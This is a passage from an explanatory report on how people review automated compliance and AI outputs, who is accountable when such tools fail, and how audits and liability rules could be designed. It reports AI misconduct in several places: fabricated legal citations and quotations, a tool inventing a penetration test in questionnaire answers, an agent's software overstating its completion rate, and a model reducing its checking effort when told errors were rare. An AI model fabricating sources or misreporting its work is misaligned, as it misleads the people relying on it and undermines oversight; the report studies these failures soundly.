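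Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing "harmless" verdicts because they tend to agree with the software. The product already closes those reports automatically, which saves a lot of time when nearly nine in ten reports are harmless. But if nobody reviews these verdicts, every attack that the software wrongly clears gets through. If analysts review them, 46% of those attacks would get through, or perhaps 17% if the analysts hadn't seen the verdict.

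A study of legal work is more encouraging. Courts in California decide many debt cases by default because the defendant never responds, and staff have a few minutes to check each case against about a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 default judgments that one court had granted and found that four had defects that should have prevented the judgment. They then built an assistant that gives a verdict on each of seven requirements and supports it with quotations that ordinary code has first located in the case file.

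The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who reviewed up to 12 cases each. Average accuracy rose from about 88% without the assistant to 93% with it, and students spent 26% less time on each requirement. They gained most where they would otherwise have searched many pages. For example, their errors about the date of the last payment fell by 47%.

Results for finding defects were more mixed. With the assistant, students caught 95% of the requests that were inconsistent with the original complaint, up from 58% without it. But they caught 67% of the address defects, down from 75%, and 76% of the defects in the stated debt, down from 82%. Each decline was at most two cases, so both may be due to chance.

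Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone would have scored about 92.6%, against 93.1% for the students who used it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software, and on balance the students corrected few of its errors. Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance may develop over weeks of use, which a four-hour study can't measure.

### Which errors people notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers a task close to compliance work: checking greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

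Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Organisations most need human judgement for this last kind of error. The study had no comparison group working without AI suggestions, so some of the misses may reflect the difficulty of the task more than trust in AI.

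A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, when they had to type in a correction for each figure they rejected. The lender could avoid this effect by letting a reviewer reject a verdict with one click and having someone else work out the correction.

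Professionals can also accept automated output too readily. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people who audited AI systems found more successful attacks with the help of software agents, but often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. ICPAS (2026), the Illinois accountants' society, describes an experiment in which experienced auditors made the opposite error and discounted good specialist advice because it relied heavily on AI.

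### Explanations and time pressure

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or make the error more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. The court assistant's quotations fit this pattern because a student could confirm one in seconds.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a simulated alert queue, with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students as participants.

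| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The last design took less than a second longer than the plain bar, so better explanations don't have to slow reviewers down much. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The study was small, and its author works for a security vendor. Every participant saw AI recommendations, so the study can't show whether any of the designs is better than working without AI.

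Other evidence is less favourable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a fault. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the review caught the errors.

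The clearest recent test of time pressure is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice after first giving their own estimates. In 38 cases, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong judgement because of good advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Both counts depend on how often the advice was wrong, so they don't show whether AI advice would help in ordinary practice.

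### Checks that nobody makes

People at work, unlike participants in an experiment, can skip looking at the output. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite court sanctions. According to the Law Gazette (2026), a database of court decisions involving content invented by AI listed 1,598 cases by 9 June. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, so these failures have little to do with how hard the check is. Nobody counts the fabricated citations that lawyers catch before filing, so the totals don't show what share lawyers miss.

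Software can do some of this checking. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal briefs. But its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right, so a person still has to review them.

*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026) describes a survey in which teams that skip checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. The survey shows only a correlation between two things that teams said about themselves, so it doesn't establish that checking prevents fines. An understaffed team might skip its checks and also be fined for missing a filing deadline. Teams that admit to skipping checks may also be more willing to report fines.

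### Thirty-seven reviewers

Reviewers can check carefully only if they have time. The large service's filter, described in the earlier section on updating defences, raised about 5,100 flags a day.

```
5,100 flags * 3 minutes = 15,300 minutes = 255 hours a day
255 hours / 7 hours     = 36.4, so 37 reviewers
```

The service runs every day, so it needs 51 reviewers if each works five days a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. If two reviewers were on duty, each flag would get about ten seconds.

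The work is also monotonous. At three minutes a flag, one reviewer reads 140 a day, of which two or three are real attacks. A reviewer who marked every flag "harmless" without reading it would be right 98% of the time but miss every attack, and a manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would rate that reviewer highly.

The lender's assistant produces only about 50 flags a day, which one person can review in two and a half hours. Larger services have to reduce the number of flags or choose which ones people see.

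### Choosing what people review

A popular remedy is to have people review only the cases in which the software reports low confidence. This works when the input shows signs of a problem, such as a blurred scan or two documents that disagree, but not when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, an automated adviser that still gives the AI Act's old deadlines may report high confidence, in which case nobody reviews the answer.

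*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian law, and all of them struggled with changes to statutes. The rate of wrong answers given with high confidence was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Raising the confidence threshold below which people review answers would catch some of these errors, but with scores that high, people would soon be reviewing almost everything.

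A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show how much review a tool will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

A random sample can reveal mistakes that the software made with high confidence, because every case has the same chance of review. The sample must include cases that the software approved. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no wrong verdicts is 0.99 to the power n.

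```
0.99^298 = 0.0500...   (just above 5%)
0.99^299 = 0.0495...   (just below 5%)
```

The lender therefore has to review 299 verdicts to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. This assumes that the reviewer recognises an error on sight. The next table uses detection rates from the phishing and emissions studies, though those rates may not apply exactly to the lender's work.

| Reviewer | Errors noticed | Sample needed |
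|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 299 |
| Judges without seeing the verdict | 83% | 360 |
| Sees the verdict first | 54% | 554 |
| Has to apply the rules to spot the error | 31% | 965 |

Detecting a problem also takes fewer cases than measuring how common it is. To estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 1,500 cases. Estimating the rate of rare disasters takes far larger samples, so the lender should sample more heavily where a mistake would be serious.

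An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and then introducing one known error. Suppose the lender hides 20 wrong verdicts in a month's work and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, the best estimate is that there were 50 real errors and they missed 20. With only 20 planted errors, the range for missed errors is wide, from about 7 to about 53. The estimate of missed errors will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones, as swapped digits would be. Someone must remove every planted verdict before anyone acts on it.

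Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people who never find anything have little reason to keep looking. The only direct evidence for this comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts of financial statements with a true error rate of 30%. It made about seven fewer look-ups when told that the rate was 3%. Replacing tired reviewers with a model may therefore not solve the problem.

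Finally, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the verdicts were only 11% faster per email overall, a difference that could be chance, so hiding the verdict at first might add little time to that kind of work. It would add more to a task like the court review, where the students saved time because the assistant had already found the evidence. Reviewers would also have more disagreements with the software to settle, because analysts without it wrongly flagged 35% of the emails it had correctly cleared.

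An invented example helps compare the remedies. The lender's compliance software gives 1,000 verdicts a month, of which 50 are wrong. It marks 200 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. Staff have time to review 200 verdicts, and they catch errors at the same rates as the phishing analysts.

| Verdicts reviewed | Errors among them | Caught, verdict shown | Caught, own verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
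| All 200 uncertain ones | 30 | 16 | 25 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 150 uncertain, 50 confident | 24 | 13 | 20 |

Reviewing only the uncertain verdicts catches the most errors, but the lender would never learn about the 20 errors among the confident ones. The mixed design catches slightly fewer errors but also checks some confident verdicts. After six months, staff would have read 300 of these, about enough to detect a 1% error rate if they missed nothing. I expect most organisations would be better off with a similar mix, in which reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the system's verdict and a few planted errors test how well they catch mistakes.

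### An agent that sorts and people who decide

A March 2026 audit shows what can go wrong when people see only the borderline cases. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) used an agent built on GPT-5 to audit 456 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. California residents have the right to request the data that companies hold about them, and the agent followed each site's request process up to the point of submission. It looked for eight "dark patterns", meaning designs that mislead or obstruct the user.

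The agent completed the process on 81% of the sites, at an average cost of about $0.52 per site. Login puzzles, crashes and complicated forms stopped it on the rest, so people would have to examine more than 80 sites from the beginning. The agent's browser software also overstated its success. It reported that the agent had finished 95% of the 100 sites that the researchers had examined by hand, but the figure was 87% under a stricter check.

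The agent's labels were right 86.7% of the time on the sites it completed in that group, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 74.4%. It found 90.9% of the cases in which a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of those in which a site hid information users needed. When it correctly found a pattern, its explanation almost always matched the evidence.

Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to sort websites and leaving borderline cases to human reviewers. They did not test that arrangement, and the recall figures suggest a weakness in it. If the agent never opens a collapsed section of a privacy policy, it may report that the site hides nothing, and the site would then not be sent to a reviewer as a borderline case. A regulator would therefore also need people to check a random sample of the sites the agent had cleared.

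Those people would need a shared standard. When two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sites, their agreement was only 0.52 (kappa). It rose to 0.74 on the next 20 after they discussed their disagreements. One recurring question was whether a site that demands government identification is preventing fraud or discouraging requests. Until the regulator settles how much proof of identity is reasonable, the outcome of a borderline case may depend on who reviews it.

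## Who is accountable when automated compliance fails

Suppose the lender buys a compliance tool that reads its access records every night. For five months the tool reports that nobody outside the approved list can open the stored loan applications. But a software update has made the tool skip one backup, and a former employee copies 8,000 applications from it. Customers, the regulator and the board will all ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

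- Who had the duty to protect the applications? The lender did, under data protection law.
- Who caused the failure? The former employee, the vendor whose update broke the check, and perhaps an engineer at the lender who saw the number of checked files fall and didn't ask why.
- Who must explain it and repair the damage? Mostly the lender, which normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and must warn customers if the risk to them is high. But only the vendor can explain its update.

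Who caused a breach, who had a duty to the customers, and who must answer for it are separate questions, but people often answer one and treat the others as settled. A vendor can cause a breach even if it had no duty to the customers, and a director who never used the software can still be held accountable.

### Where the law puts the duty

EU law assigns duties according to what an organisation does with a system or which sector it works in. Two of the main laws also place duties on the organisation's managers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and most other regulated financial firms, and the NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing.

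| Legal text | Who has the duty | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 16 and 17 | Provider | Ensure that the high-risk system meets the requirements, and document the responsibilities of management and staff |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it |
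| DORA, Article 5 | Management body | Approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for IT risk, and bear ultimate responsibility for that risk |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Management body | Approve the cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and attend training |

The lender is both provider and deployer of its credit model, so both AI Act rows will apply to it from December 2027. Under Article 47, a provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up a declaration of conformity. If a language model drafts the declaration and the lender signs it without noticing a false statement, the lender is responsible for that statement. The vendor of the compliance tool does not become a provider of the credit model by inspecting it.

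NIS2 requires EU member states to ensure that managers can be held liable when their organisation breaches its security duties. As a last resort, authorities can seek to temporarily ban chief executives of the most important organisations from managing them. NIS2 lists banking among its sectors, but DORA's more specific rules take precedence for banks. A lender without a banking or payment licence may fall outside both, though data protection law still applies to it.

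Buying a compliance tool does not transfer any of these duties to the vendor. Article 6 of DORA lets a financial firm outsource the verification of its own compliance but leaves the firm "fully responsible" for it, and Article 28 applies the same principle to IT services in general. NIS2 requires an organisation to manage the security risks of its suppliers, so buying a tool gives it another supplier to manage. Under FedRAMP's rules for US cloud services, described earlier, the provider is also accountable for data that an outside tool supplied.

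Buying a compliance tool changes who can carry out the compliance duty. Before the lender bought its tool, an employee read the access lists and could have told the board which backups she had checked. Afterwards, that knowledge is in the vendor's code. The board has the same legal responsibility but knows less about what was checked, unless it negotiates a right to see how the check works.

### The allegations against Delve

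The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. It went through Y Combinator in 2024 and raised $32 million the following year. In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a former client accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

In a normal SOC 2 examination, the company describes its systems and controls. An independent accountant then designs tests, carries them out and writes conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's template already contained the tests and the conclusions. It also alleges that the client added a short company description, a network diagram, a staff chart and a signature, and that audit firms approved the result without real checking.

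The evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to its clients' reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same oddly worded sentence about device security in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports, which are supposed to show that controls worked over a period, included a statement that the auditor could not test the control on staff changes because no significant change had occurred, or the control on deleting customer data because no customer had left. They also all contained the same sentence about security incidents, with the same word missing.

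Somebody must have written the sentence once and copied it, because coincidence can't explain the repetition. If each company has a 5% chance of a significant change among its key people in three months, the chance that none of 259 companies has one is 0.95 to the power 259, or about 1 in 600,000.

That doesn't settle whether the audits were fake. Delve's chief executive told clients that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. Drafts can legitimately contain standard text if an auditor later tests each control and replaces any text that proves untrue. The dispute is therefore about what the auditors did between the draft and the signature, and their working papers would be much better evidence of that than the drafts.

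Delve denied the accusations. On 20 March it replied that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor, according to TechInformed. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes the company as saying it has "never signed an audit report" and comparing itself to tax preparation software. That statement could be true even if the central allegation is also true, because a company can write a report's conclusions and have someone else sign it.

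DeepDelver's account of the author's own employer is just as relevant to accountability. The company adopted Delve's ready-made policies although its staff knew they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. When a prospective customer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's software generated answers from those policies, including a reference to a 200-hour penetration test that had never happened. The company noticed the false answer and kept quiet. At least one client therefore knowingly passed false statements to its own customers, and Delve's faults don't excuse that, even if every accusation against Delve is correct.

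By early April, Delve and Y Combinator had ended their relationship. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported on 9 April that the company had quietly disappeared from the programme's directory. Investors and accelerators can drop a company to protect their own reputations, so this is weak evidence of fraud. Analytics Drift reported that, as of 4 April, the American accountants' institute had not issued a ruling, no one had taken enforcement action under US health-privacy law, and the securities regulator had not opened an investigation.

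### What the LiteLLM malware proves

The accusations drew far more attention because of an attack the same month on LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. Developers were downloading LiteLLM more than three million times a day, and Delve had handled its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification.

On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) says they were quarantined almost three hours after the upload. A researcher found the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer.

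The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its release process and that had been compromised five days earlier. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said the damage was worse because the company had shared one build environment between tasks, stored permanent release credentials in it, and not specified a fixed version of Trivy for the build to fetch.

The breach is only weak evidence that the certificates were worthless. Apostol points out in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that such certificates are meant to show that a company has policies that make incidents less likely. Honestly audited companies suffer attacks too. Suppose that one certificate in ten is a sham and that companies with sham certificates suffer attacks like this twice as often as those with genuine ones. After an attack, the chance that the victim's certificate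 was a sham would then rise from 10% to about 18%.

The three weaknesses are more informative, because an auditor could have found each of them beforehand. If the report stated that an auditor had tested how LiteLLM protected its release credentials and found no problem, somebody should be able to produce a record of the test. If the report didn't cover release credentials, it could be accurate and still irrelevant to this attack.

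An attack in October also weakens the inference. LiteLLM had announced in March that it would seek new certificates with the help of independent auditors and Vanta, a competitor of Delve. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process again and published another version with credential-stealing malware. Few people would treat the October attack as proof that Vanta committed fraud.

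### The lawsuit

Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a data breach through the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Five class actions followed within a week. Of the four that ComplianceHub (2026) describes in detail, three name only Mercor as a defendant. One alleges that Mercor had no multi-factor authentication and left sensitive data unencrypted, failures that no supplier could have caused.

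The amended complaint in the White and Beltran case, filed in a Texas federal court on 5 April, also names Delve and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. It alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. DeepDelver's anonymous post counted the same number of SOC 2 reports, so the complaint probably repeats that figure and doesn't confirm it. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's break with Delve as an implicit admission that the certificates were inadequate, but a company might well leave a supplier during a scandal whatever it thought of its own certificates.

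To win against Delve, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove that the reports were false, that Mercor relied on them when it chose LiteLLM, and that a genuine audit would have led LiteLLM to close the gap that the attackers used. Reliance is harder to prove because Mercor was not a Delve customer. ComplianceHub stressed in April that the claims were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. The public record from that spring contains no finding that Delve committed fraud.

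In the Delve case, the three questions have different answers. LiteLLM had to secure its own releases, and its auditors had to test independently. The immediate cause was a criminal group that exploited a weakness in a fourth organisation's scanner. The people whose passports and interviews may have leaked had dealt only with Mercor, so they have to ask it first for an explanation.

### Purolea and Deloitte

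Two simpler cases involve one organisation that relied on AI and one authority or client that objected.

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea, a company that had relied on AI agents for its manufacturing documents. A warning letter notifies a company that the FDA has found significant violations and expects corrections, but it is not a fine or a court ruling. The agency addressed the letter to Purolea, not to the agents' supplier. Under the FDA's manufacturing rules for drugs (21 CFR 211.22), a company's quality control unit is responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, with no exception for text drafted by software. Even if an agent left out a required step, the manufacturer would still be responsible for knowing about it.

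In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the federal employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered the rules and software that the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

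Deloitte had a duty to its client to deliver sound work, had missed the errors in its own review, and repaired part of the damage. Accountability worked fairly well, partly because the arrangement was simple. One firm had put its name on the report, one client had paid for it, and an outsider could check the citations in a library catalogue. To check a SOC 2 report, an outsider would need access to the company's systems and the auditor's files.

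The refund compensated the department for a defective report. If a bad recommendation had led to wrongful penalties, the jobseekers would have had no contract with Deloitte under which to seek a remedy.

### Too little blame, or too much on one person

In each of these cases, people could have found the problem by reading the documents. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias considered machines for which that isn't possible. He observed that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen. Blaming the maker or the operator would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in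 responsibility.

The lender's credit model is a mild example of the responsibility gap. If it learns from a fraud ring's repaid loans to treat one employer's staff as low-risk, no engineer chose that rule. But the engineers knew that poisoning was possible and chose to retrain on new loans without a review, so they could foresee this kind of failure, though not this instance. For most automated compliance, I think the gap is smaller than Matthias feared, because an organisation can always ask what its staff knew about the risk when they switched the software on. The gap is larger for defences that rewrite themselves every night, since the staff may never have seen the version that failed.

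Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the control-room staff. A light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected in bad weather and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so.

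An analyst with 140 alerts a day will miss some attacks, and automation bias makes this more likely. When an attack gets through, the log shows her name next to the approval, but not who decided how many alerts she had to review. Compliance work has the same problem whenever software does the reading and a person clicks "approve".

The usual answer to Matthias is that organisations can settle who is responsible before a failure happens. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high rank could agree in advance, as part of the job, to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, including what she can't predict. A bank's board is already in much the same position under DORA.

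An agreement made in advance can close the gap for customers who lost money and want somebody who has to answer their questions and pay them. It does less for those who want to know who deserves moral blame, because signing a document doesn't make a person guilty of something she could neither foresee nor prevent. The agreement may even create a crumple zone if the signatory had little choice, so Champagne and Tonkens' proposal is fairest when she is senior enough to refuse.

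The proposal also works best inside one organisation. Nobody at Mercor, LiteLLM or the developer of Trivy could have signed for the whole chain.

### A named person and a record of the decision

The most direct remedy is therefore to name the person who accepts each residual risk. British banking regulation assigns areas of responsibility to individual senior managers. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a company in the same group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the risks of this outsourcing. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. So regulators can hold a named person responsible for trusting a supplier too easily and still penalise the organisation.

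Elish makes the case against naming an accountable person. At the lender, a compliance officer might be accountable for the tool's errors while the finance director decides whether to pay for manual checks. Article 26 of the AI Act reflects this difficulty by requiring that oversight staff have authority and support as well as training. A reasonable test is whether the named person has the power to delay a launch. Personal fines may also make good managers refuse the job or demand so many controls that the business suffers.

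A log of decisions protects the person who signs, because it shows what she knew at the time. For the compliance tool, the lender's entry might read:

```
decision:     the tool replaces the monthly manual review of access
known risk:   the tool sees only storage listed in the inventory
objection:    security engineer wants 20 accounts checked by hand
accepted by:  head of lending, until 30 June
reopen if:    the number of files checked falls by more than 5%
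```

The last line would have exposed the skipped backup if the backup held enough of the files and somebody was watching the number. The line about the objection may be the most valuable after a failure, but people are also most likely to leave it out. Opposing lawyers can often obtain such records, so staff have a reason to write them blandly or discuss the real objections over the phone.

Automatic logs avoid part of that problem but have other limitations. Kang and colleagues, whose SecODD design for automated defence was discussed earlier, propose that software record the alert, the model and policy versions, the scores, the commands and any human override. Their example audit passes if at least 95% of the required records are available, so it could pass even if the record of a command that took a server offline is missing. Even a complete log of what the software did wouldn't show why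 the organisation trusted it.

### Degrees of independence

The allegations against Delve concern auditors' independence, which accountants treat as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. Their protocol covers audits of AI agents and audits by them. Two of the scales are as follows.

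| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation reviews itself | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Changes by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | Changes after the record was made |
| 3 | A body that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before the record was made |

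The remaining scale measures how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, such as language models from the same family. The grade for the whole audit is the lowest of the three scores. Suppose an outside firm (2) audits the lender's chat assistant using an agent built on the same language model (0) and the vendor's logs (1). The audit gets a 0, however reputable the firm is.

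An auditor that shares technology with the system it is checking may fail for the same reason as that system. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this risk with a formula from reliability engineering. In it, g is the chance that a shared weakness makes every reviewer miss a fault, and q is the chance that a reviewer misses it for reasons specific to that reviewer.

```
chance that all k reviewers miss the fault = g + (1 - g) * q^k
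```

If reviewers of the same kind all miss the same 10% of faults (g), and each independently misses 20% of the rest (q), one reviewer misses 28% of faults and two together miss 13.6%, but even a hundred can't get below 10%. Two unrelated reviewers who each miss 28% would together miss only 7.8%. The advantage of using unrelated reviewers depends on the size of g. If g is 5% and q is still 20%, four reviewers of the same kind together miss 5.2% of faults, slightly fewer than the 5.8% missed by two unrelated reviewers with the same individual miss rate.

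The formula also overestimates how well reviewers with nothing in common catch each other's misses. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that their model leaves this out. Their most striking result, that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, also comes from this kind of calculation. They assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. Nobody has measured either figure, so the 5.9% is an illustration of the model, not a finding about real audits.

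The grading is still useful for assessing a report. If DeepDelver's description is right, the audit firms were separate companies, which would earn a 2 on the first scale, but much of the evidence was ready-made text that clients accepted with a click, which would earn a 0 on the second. A customer who asked only whether the auditor was independent would have been reassured without learning about the problem with the evidence.

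One drawback of taking the lowest grade is that an organisation may replace its internal reviewers with an outside firm and see no change in its score. The top grade for control is also expensive, since someone other than the lender would have to choose and pay the auditor, which is plausible for a large bank but unlikely for a small lender. A high grade also doesn't make the audit relevant. One company that applied the scheme to records of its own web pages found 74 readings that had stopped at the software's size limit. Each could carry a valid signature and still describe only the first part of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

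### Making the vendor pay

Vendors of compliance tools would take more care if they paid for the damage their errors cause. They often pay little, because contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If a lender pays €15,000 a year for its tool, and the tool's error leads to a skipped backup that costs the lender €400,000, it might recover less than 4% of its loss.

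The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim. Whether the lender can recover its commercial losses therefore still depends on its contract. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

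Higher liability also has drawbacks. A small vendor that owed €400,000 to each of several hundred customers would go bankrupt, so its promise to pay would be worth only as much as its insurance. Vendors that could survive would charge more, and some would refuse customers with old or messy systems, who arguably need the help most. The lender might also check the tool's reports less carefully if it expected someone else to pay. A compromise would be to lift the cap for errors that only the vendor could have prevented, such as an update that silently skips a backup, and have the lender pay for losses caused by an inventory that was wrong from the start.

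### A safe harbour for documented care

A safe harbour rewards organisations that can prove they were careful. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business that maintains and follows a written security programme based on a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO 27001, can use this as a defence against certain claims after a breach.

Kang and colleagues propose a version for software that defends networks by itself. An organisation qualifies only if it meets all seven conditions:

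- it has declared in writing what the software may and may not do
- people authorise serious actions in advance and review them within a set time
- an independent party has tested the software within those limits
- the logs reveal any tampering
- the organisation installs safety updates by the vendor's deadline
- staff rehearse overriding the software and undoing its actions
- the organisation reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days

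The researchers describe this as a way to organise evidence about due care, and don't claim that it would give anyone legal immunity. In the invented case described earlier, software mistook an approved migration for ransomware. The researchers trace this failure to several parties, which is more informative than looking only for the person immediately responsible. The deploying organisation hadn't told the software about the migration, the supplier hadn't made the detection robust enough, and the infrastructure provider had a part in delivering the logs.

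They also offer a score for how strongly the evidence points to the deploying organisation.

```
score = a * (1 if the action was outside the limits, otherwise 0)
      + b * (1 - chance that a person could have intervened in time)
      + c * (1 if a safe-harbour condition failed, otherwise 0)
```

Policymakers choose the weights a, b and c, which cannot be determined from logs, and their choice can reverse the result. Suppose one organisation's software acted outside its limits, but staff had a 90% chance of stopping it and all seven conditions held. A second organisation's software stayed within its limits, but staff had only a 20% chance of stopping it and the logs failed. With every weight at 1, the first organisation scores 1.1 and the second scores 1.8, which is worse. If a rises to 3, the first scores 3.1 and the second still scores 1.8, so the first is now worse.

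The main objection to any safe harbour is that it rewards documents. An organisation that can buy ready-made policies and board minutes can also buy seven folders of evidence, so the defence is only as good as the independent testing behind it. A safe harbour may also leave victims uncompensated. If the lender met every condition and the former employee still copied 8,000 applications, customers would lose just as much but have a weaker claim against the only company they had dealt with. A legislature could address this by letting documented care reduce the fine but not the duty to compensate customers. The lender would still have a reason to keep honest records.

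## What cheaper compliance would change in AI regulation

Decision logs, rehearsed rollbacks and independent audits cost money, and companies cite that cost whenever a legislature proposes a new duty. If software could do most of the compliance work, a rule that is too expensive today might be worth having in three years. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) explore what this would mean for laws on AI. The two legal scholars usually disagree about such laws. O'Keefe worries more about regulating too late, and Frazier about regulating too early.

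### The argument and its limits

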